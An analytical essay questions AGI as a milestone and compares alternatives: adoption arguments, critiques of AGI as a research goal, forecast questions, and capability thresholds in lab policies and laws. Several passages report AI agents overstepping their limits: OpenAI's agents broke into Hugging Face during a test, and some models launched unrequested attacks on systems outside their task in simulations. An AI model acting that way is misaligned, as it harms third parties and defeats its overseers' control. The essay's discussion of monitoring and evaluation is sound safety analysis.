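Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any date would mark a turning point. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology in May 2025, they compared AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal because the explosion was unmistakable and its effects were immediate. They don't expect AGI to be unmistakable or to have immediate effects.

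*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI affects the economy only when people use it. The essay separates inventing a method, building products with it and getting organisations to adopt them. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can move. The essay also calls electricity and the internet normal, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial.

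Their main example is factories, which Narayanan described to a machine-learning conference in July 2026, in a talk that AI as Normal Technology published. Steam-powered factories ran on one huge engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first swapped the engine for an electric generator and gained little. The large gains came when they put power wherever they needed it and rearranged the building around the assembly line, a change that took 40 years and also meant hiring and training workers differently.

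On this view, whether an AI meets OpenAI's definition of AGI depends on the world as much as on the system. An AI can't outperform medical researchers at their whole job unless people let it run experiments on patients, however clever it is. Nobody can determine in a laboratory whether an AI meets the definition, so Narayanan and Kapoor think people will be able to identify AGI only in retrospect.

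They also claimed that a company's declaration of AGI would have no practical consequences. That was wrong at the time for at least two companies, because under a clause in their agreement, a declaration would have changed Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. The companies have since dropped that clause, and the declarations of September 2026 did not visibly change how people work.

How slow adoption must be is less certain. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing work inside real organisations, and that this determines how fast adoption can happen. Ajeya Cotra asks what would happen if models could instead transfer what they learn from areas where data is easy to collect. A model that already knew how to deal with an angry customer or a missing invoice would need much less time in each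 new office. Electric motors could not transfer learning in this way, so the 40 years may be a poor guide to how long AI adoption will take.

*AI is not normal technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor are too quick to infer from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with past technologies. A technology could spread slowly and still be unlike anything before it. The journalist Derek Thompson similarly notes that cars changed the world but never turned themselves into fighter jets.

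Harm can also come before adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which people give it. They argue that people can choose to keep even a very capable AI under human oversight. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. No customer had adopted them, and OpenAI had not meant to give them access to another company's systems. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI built a poor barrier and can build a better one. That is fair, but it means control depends on engineering, which can fail, as well as on people's choices. Their essay also leaves out military AI, and governments might adopt that much faster than offices adopt AI.

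### One threshold that might matter

The most serious reply to Narayanan and Kapoor concerns AI that automates its own research. If such a system could improve itself quickly, the year after it arrived might bring more change than ten years of ordinary products spreading.

They conceded in the May 2025 essay that they could be wrong about this, and called for early warning systems. They gave two reasons to doubt unbounded acceleration. The results would still reach the rest of the economy at human speed, and research has bottlenecks, including computing costs, data that only people can collect, and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. METR's estimate that Anthropic now moves about twice as fast as before weakens the second reason a little, though a doubling is far less than the acceleration they had in mind.

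The concession has since become more prominent. In the April 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they then described their thesis as an account of how AI affects society, not a forecast of particular effects, and called it "a very weak claim". At the conference in July 2026, Narayanan's first point was that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as self-improvement. He added that he was not particularly worried about it and that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

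This looks like a change of emphasis rather than of mind. Narayanan and Kapoor still class the essay on milestones as foundational in *At a glance*, a list of their main essays that runs to August 2026. In Persuasion's 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the effects to take decades.

But the weak version of the thesis applies only if AI is like ordinary technologies. Someone who thinks AI will automate its own research next year can accept that ordinary technologies spread slowly and still expect a sudden change. Refuting that view requires the specific arguments about bottlenecks.

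The reply also has a limit, because AGI and automated research are different events. A company could have AI that improves AI but can't manage a café, or AI that matches an ordinary person at most things but adds little to research. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, recommends that anyone who expects an abrupt change should name the milestone they think will cause it and explain why. Her examples include fully automated AI research and AI as adaptable as a person. On that advice, it is still worth asking for a date, but it should be the date of the named milestone.

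### Does the goal distort research?

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues care less about when AGI arrives than about what researchers do in the meantime. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, they describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- **Illusion of consensus:** people use the same word and assume they share a goal.
- **Bad science:** a vague goal makes it hard to say which result would count as failure.
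- **Supposed neutrality:** researchers treat a choice about what to value as a technical matter.
- **Goal lottery:** luck or money picks the goal, and its merits don't.
- **Generality debt:** developers promise a tool for everything and put off deciding what it is for.
- **Exclusion:** users, specialists in other fields and poorer institutions have little say.

Generality debt is the most useful idea on the list. Engineers can test a drill under its normal operating conditions, but they can't do the same for a system advertised for any task in any setting, because nobody can list those conditions. The paper finds at least eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, from the number of tasks to whether the test material appeared in training, and criticizes most papers for not specifying which one applies.

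The evidence that pursuing AGI causes these problems is weaker. Researchers chase top scores on narrow benchmarks too, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues present several of the traps as old problems. One of their examples of a goal lottery is OpenAI's choice to define AGI by economic value. But another, the long neglect of deep learning while companies invested in expert systems, happened before "AGI" was a common term. Showing that the goal makes these problems worse would require comparing research aimed at AGI with similar research that isn't. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite many studies of the problems but don't make this comparison.

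They recommend more specific goals, a wider variety of them, and a larger role for outsiders in choosing them. In practice, one change would be to spread computing power over more kinds of research. Goldfeder and colleagues also want variety, because they think that nearly everyone is building the same kind of model and that this kind has a built-in flaw. They repeat LeCun's argument that errors compound. If each step has a chance e of going wrong, an answer n steps long is right with this probability:

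P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With one error in every thousand steps, an answer of 10,000 steps would almost never be right (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005). But the formula assumes that the model never notices a mistake or goes back to fix it. Claude could do both in the Riemann proof because Lean checked each step, so the flaw is more serious where no such checker exists. That is a good reason to fund other approaches, and it doesn't depend on AGI.

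Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider keeping AGI as the goal and defining it better. They credit the "Levels of AGI" framework with avoiding some of the traps, and admit that they can't rule out further improvements. They still reject this approach, partly because people want AGI to be a single goal for the whole field, which conflicts with variety, and partly because the term is now so hyped that careful definitions can't fix it. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest benefiting human beings. That goal is kinder than AGI, but it is also vaguer and would not meet their own demand for specific language.

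A reader can accept these objections and still want to know the date. People ask when a river will flood even though they don't want it to, and companies are pursuing AGI whether or not it is a wise aim. The objection does apply to forecasts that influence what research gets done. If a funder cuts a ten-year project because a forecast puts AGI three years away, the field has narrowed even if the forecast proves false.

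### What a rough date is good for

Some decisions have to be made years ahead. Suppose a student is considering a medical specialty that takes ten years to learn, costs her $300,000 in fees and lost pay, and then earns her $50,000 a year more than her next choice. She breaks even after six years of practice, so she needs the job to last at least 16 years from now. Her best choice therefore depends on whether the median forecast for AGI is 2030 or 2060.

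She needs to know when hospitals will stop hiring people for that specialty. That could happen before AGI, if a narrower system can do the work, or long after, if the law requires a doctor. Hinton's mistaken advice about radiologists shows the risk of treating a forecast of AI's abilities as a forecast of jobs.

Narayanan's conference talk gives some support to asking about timing, because its career advice depends on what AI will be able to do and when. He said someone who expects AI to replace all their work within a few years might sensibly try to make money quickly, while someone who expects AI to amplify their abilities should build skills. He thinks people who wrongly choose the first path will waste a very good time to learn.

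Governments can often decide whether to act without a precise forecast of when AGI will arrive. Suppose a safety law takes four years to write and enforce, costs $1 billion, and would prevent $20 billion of harm if AGI arrived in that time. The law is worth starting if the chance of AGI within four years is above 5%. An official who thinks the chance is 15% and one who thinks it is 60% should both start, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first. If most estimates were between 2% and 8%, more work on the forecast would be worth paying for.

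### Giving up the word near the deadline

Several lab leaders and other executives now criticise the term AGI. Most of the remarks in the middle column appear in Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing About*, but Huang's is from Nvidia's August 2026 earnings call.

| Speaker | On the term | On whether AGI is near |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "not a super useful term" | OpenAI will have AGI internally by the end of 2026 |
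| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | He has "always disliked" it | Powerful AI by the end of 2026 or in 2027 |
| Daniela Amodei, Anthropic | "outdated" | Some models have already reached a kind of AGI |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | The milestone is senseless | "AGI has arrived" (11 days later) |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Self-declared AGI is "benchmark hacking" | Not soon, as Microsoft's contract then defined it |

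Gizmodo suspects that the companies are backing away because large language models can't reach AGI. That was a reasonable guess at the time, but later events don't fit it well. A company that had privately given up would be unlikely to set itself a public deadline a few months away, as Altman did in August, or to welcome reporters to the "AGI era", as Brockman did in September.

Nadella is the most consistent of the five, since he doubted both the label and the date. Dario Amodei is also consistent, because although he dislikes the term, he replaced it with a description of what the AI would do and kept giving dates for it, so outsiders can still check whether he was right. Altman's and Huang's claims are harder to test. Someone who calls the term useless and then announces that AGI has arrived, or soon will, gets attention without saying how to check the claim.

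Sceptics can avoid a test as well. If a critic says for years that machines lack general intelligence, then decides the phrase is meaningless just as machines start passing the tests, the timing looks suspicious. This suspicion is weaker for the main pragmatist papers, which came well before Astra or the Riemann proof. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues published theirs in February 2025, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote theirs that spring.

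People may have good reasons to drop a term even if they do so at a convenient moment, when more is at stake in using it. But they can still say what result would have met their old definition and whether any system has achieved it. OpenAI published its definition in 2018, so outsiders can judge Astra and its successors by it, whatever the company's executives now think of the term.

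## Which capabilities can be tracked instead?

In September 2026, OpenAI's president suggested that GPT-6 Astra belonged to the "AGI era", a claim that didn't oblige anyone to do anything. The same month, the company concluded that the model had reached the "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks, so it let only a small group use the model's full abilities.

Aguilera Briones leaves company safety levels out of the comparison of AGI definitions because companies use those levels to decide what to release. Research on how AI systems behave and what risks they pose can also continue without an agreed definition of AGI.

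### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold has four parts: a named ability, a test for it, a level, and a consequence if a model reaches that level. An earlier policy from Anthropic included one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached the level if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use such weapons. Anthropic then had to apply stricter standards to the model's release and to its protection against theft. It reasoned that such a model would enable many more people to do this kind of damage, and that there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate.

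Anthropic calls these "if-then" commitments and adopted them in 2023 for risks that didn't exist yet but could appear quickly. A company that makes one doesn't have to forecast when the ability will arrive, because the same rule works in 2027 or 2040 as long as someone keeps running the tests.

### Astra and the "Critical" level

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cyber capability if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks of every severity on them, without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

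On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at this level. It therefore paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

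*Path to Astra* (2026) describes the further evidence OpenAI then gathered. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it broke into a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

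The definition refers to "many" systems, but the published evidence covers only one browser and one operating system, and the announcement doesn't give the number of systems the experts tried. OpenAI may have more evidence than it released, but outsiders have to trust its conclusion.

OpenAI still released Astra two days after the finding because it judged that its new safeguards were sufficient. It limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first and planned to extend access to people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also mistakenly stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to security.

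All of this would have happened if every researcher had agreed that Astra was AGI, or if none had.

### Weapons, research and a simulated network

Anthropic now has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers help with known kinds of weapon, and the higher one new kinds that could do much more damage. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, the company wrote that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it hadn't reached the higher level. A government biologist could use that finding, even though it doesn't show whether Mythos 5 can do an accountant's job.

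Anthropic's threshold for AI research has become more precise. An earlier version covered a model that could either do all the work of an entry-level researcher or cause a "dramatic acceleration" in progress. Anthropic later split these into separate levels, and the threshold for acceleration is now a doubling of the pace of progress.

Even a numerical test requires judgement. METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace was uncertain enough that the true figure could be above or below the threshold. The result also depends on whether the test counts every cause of the speed-up, since the AI Futures Project put AI's own contribution at a factor of about 1.7, which would fall short.

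Governments also run their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute has models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. A newer version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts the following month.

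Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement well. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of their nine combined successes by chance about 18% of the time. The simulated network also had no defenders, so completing the attack doesn't show that a model meets OpenAI's Critical standard, which requires well-protected targets.

### What do laws count?

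No current AI law in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois depends on whether a system is AGI. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks but needn't match people at them. Regulators presume that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The European Commission can also decide that a model below this threshold poses systemic risk because of its capabilities.

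California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York and Illinois laws also use computing power or revenue to set their thresholds.

Lawmakers like these triggers because a company can estimate its computing power before training starts, and an auditor can check its revenue. But neither measures what a model can do. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, about the pace that Cotra's early forecast missed. An ability that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take 10²⁵ in about 2.1 years. A model with that ability would then be far below California's limit and about to drop below the EU's, but it would be just as dangerous.

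California's law partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they set capability thresholds. OpenAI's Critical level therefore has some legal force, although OpenAI defines it.

Some lab leaders want lawmakers to go further. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei called for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* reports that on 30 November he proposed outside audits that could block a release, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to help build its successor. A 90-day wait would limit a company to at most about four such generations a year. These proposals don't mention AGI as a trigger either, and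 none is law.

### Rewriting "AGI by 2028"

Forecasters can also name events that can be checked. Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials should rethink plans that assume AGI is far off if AI either completes several-week software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research.

"AGI by 2028" doesn't name such an event, and it's unclear whether "by 2028" includes 2028 itself. The table replaces it with three questions, each with a deadline of 31 December 2028.

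| Question | Test | The answer is yes if |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI do long professional projects? | An independent body sets 100 unpublished projects from ten desk jobs, each about two weeks' work. Clients judge the results without knowing who produced them. | Clients accept at least as many of the AI's results as of experienced professionals' |
| Can AI learn a job by doing it? | An AI and 50 new employees spend three months in the same office. The AI may keep notes, but its developer may not retrain it. | In the last week, the AI makes no more mistakes than the median employee |
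| Does AI double the pace of AI research? | Outside evaluators study a leading company's records and estimate how fast it would move without AI. | The low end of their range for AI's contribution is at least a factor of two |

The first question is close to what Amodei means by powerful AI. The second covers the continual learning that Hassabis and Karpathy consider missing, and because it counts only mistakes, it can be answered without settling whether note-taking is real learning. The third is about the event most likely to speed up progress on the other two.

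Suppose one forecaster gives the three events chances of 70%, 30% and 60%, and another gives 40%, 10% and 50%. They disagree most about long projects and least about research. A single date for AGI from each of them wouldn't show this. If the first forecaster uses "AGI" to mean all three events together, she can't give it more than a 30% chance, the lowest of her three figures.

Their answers can also be scored. A common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between each forecast and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no) and takes the average. If the results are yes, no and yes, the scores are:

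- **First forecaster:** (0.3² + 0.3² + 0.4²) / 3 = 0.11
- **Second forecaster:** (0.6² + 0.1² + 0.5²) / 3 = 0.21

Lower scores are better, so the first forecaster did better this time. Three questions are too few to show who is the better forecaster, but both can answer new ones every year.

The questions still need a rule for what happens if nobody runs the tests. The fairest rule is to cancel the question, because counting a missing test as "no" would reward forecasters who predicted "no" even though the capability was never tested. The tests would also be expensive, particularly the second, and somebody would have to decide which ten jobs to include.

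### Who marks the test?

Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. METR's time horizons have reached a similar limit. A perfect score can show that a model has passed a low level, but not that it is still below a higher one. Sarma and colleagues recommend secret test sets, questions that change monthly and tests that a computer generates as the model takes them, all run by organisations outside the AI companies.

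As tests run out of hard tasks, evaluators will more often have to say that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability. OpenAI gave no probability when it said this about Astra. One evaluator might use the phrase at a 5% chance and another only at 30%, so they could disagree about whether to pause even with the same results. Pausing at a low probability causes more needless delays, but a company that waits for proof may already be running a dangerous model. OpenAI took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion, and in this case the early caution was justified.

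OpenAI made both judgements about its own product. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Outside tests can give different results from a developer's own. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a simulation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when it should have been solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But The Next Web reported in September that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an early version of Astra carried out an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off in the British tests, and the two simulations differed, so both sets of results may be accurate even though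 they disagree about which model is safer in this respect.

Companies can also change what they commit to do when a model reaches a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* now recommends thresholds that would call for stronger protections across the whole industry.

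One argument for this change is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. Some revisions also improve a policy, as when Anthropic split its vague threshold for AI research in two. But a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes expensive is much weaker than a law. OpenAI has said it will revise its framework too. Outsiders can at least compare the old and new versions of a framework, which they can't do when an executive changes their definition of AGI from one interview to the next.

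### What a list can miss

The best reason to keep a general term is that abilities can be more dangerous together than separate tests suggest. A model that is fairly good at hacking, persuasion and long-term planning, but below the danger level for each, might still run a fraud that needs all three. The British network simulation tests one such combination, since the model has to link 32 steps, but evaluators can only test combinations they have thought of.

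OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a general measure that could warn of abilities nobody has listed. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text in the first stage of training. OpenAI tracks its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p

Here N is the number of tokens in a text the model hasn't seen, p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all N tokens. A lower score means better predictions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that appeared as OpenAI's score fell. The middle column converts each score into a typical probability for the right token (a geometric mean), assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

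| Log-perplexity | Probability given to the right token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Not yet known |

The probability rose by only ten percentage points between the original ChatGPT and research mathematics. Nobody could have predicted the models' abilities from the score alone, and Pachocki stresses that they weren't obvious in advance. He expects more abilities to appear in the last range but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can monitor their models better. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published eight days later,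 Altman and Brockman also called for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Perplexity has serious faults as a basis for safety limits. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki conceding that companies use different test texts and that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering the score. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its model far more dangerous through reinforcement learning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also doubts that scores from different laboratories are comparable. It also reports that Pachocki proposed no initial limit or date.

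The measure is more promising as a warning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers it a good candidate for one of several tracking measures. He quotes a METR employee who thinks it is much better than computing power for pacing development, because much of the recent speed-up comes from using computing power more efficiently. If a model's score fell below any the company had seen before, its evaluators would know to look for abilities that aren't on their list, whether or not anyone called the model AGI.
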